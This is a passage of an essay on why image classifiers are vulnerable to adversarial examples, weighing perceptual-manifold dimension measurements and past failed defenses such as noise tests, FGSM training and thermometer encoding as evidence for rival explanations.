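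**High-dimensional perceptual manifolds.** Salvatore and colleagues call the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class its perceptual manifold. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. They then measure the number of dimensions in which the samples vary by the participation ratio,

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Three equal variances and no others give a ratio of 3.

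A set with more dimensions comes closer to every point. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set includes the term (D − d)/6. For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, this term is 509 when d is 20 and only 2 when d is 3,060. Robust networks should therefore have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds that lie further from random inputs.

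Both predictions held across 18 networks. For the most robust ones, the participation ratio was about 250, far below that of an ordinary network but still far above that of natural images. In a few of their classes, the sampled images began to look like horses, dogs or deer.

The method itself may produce part of this correlation. If a slight change is enough to make a network confident that noise is a cat, the search stops almost where it started, and the samples vary in nearly as many directions as the noise did. The measured dimension then partly reflects how easy the network is to fool. None of the networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, so the results do not show that reducing it would make a network more robust. If reducing it would, defenses that leave the classifier unchanged should fail, and RBF units should help, since they are confident only near their centres.

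Under all four rival explanations, adversarial training should help and most filters should fail, so the results of existing defenses can't show which explanation is right. The explanations make different predictions about experiments that few people have tried. If superposition is the main cause, a network wide enough to store every feature separately should be robust after ordinary training, but it should still be vulnerable if the data contain non-robust features that it learns to use. Gorton and Lewis's toy experiments come closest to this test, but they use only artificial data.

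### The case that failed defenses taught something

Some failures tested an explanation while relying on few other assumptions. Gu and Rigazio's noise test needed no new training, and the attacker knew nothing about the noise. When most of the images stayed misclassified, little besides the small-pockets claim could have been wrong. The collapse of FGSM training also relied on few other assumptions, because researchers separately measured when the loss stopped being nearly linear. It shows that training can remove near-linearity from these networks and still leave them vulnerable.

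Several failed defenses are stronger evidence against an explanation than one. In the invented example above, one failure with doubtful assumptions lowered an explanation's probability from 50% to 41%. Three independent failures of that kind would lower it to 26%. Supporters of the linear explanation tried saturation, thermometer encoding and deep RBF networks, and none of these produced a deep network that was both accurate and hard to fool. As such failures accumulate, it becomes less plausible that each had a separate cause.

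### The case that they did not

Saturation and thermometer encoding both hid gradients from the attacker but left the decision boundary within reach. Because they shared this flaw, their two failures are little more evidence against the linear explanation than one would be. Deep RBF networks never trained well enough to test the explanation. A researcher who accepted it in 2014 could reasonably still accept it after all three attempts.

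The failures of filters and purifiers are even less informative about the pocket explanation. The attacks that broke them targeted the filter and the classifier together, not the regions that the classifier mislabels on its own. Most of these defenses also relied on the claim that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, which is at least as much a part of the linear explanation. The on-manifold examples that Stutz and colleagues found are better evidence against that claim than any broken purifier.

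The strongest evidence against the early explanations came mostly from experiments that tested no defense. The 2013 tables included vulnerable linear classifiers, which showed that nonlinearity is not necessary for vulnerability, and the ensemble test ruled out pockets specific to one network. Tanay and Griffin's toy images showed that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. Among the defenses, the noise test is the main exception, and it was informative because it was closer to a measurement of the pockets than to a working defense.
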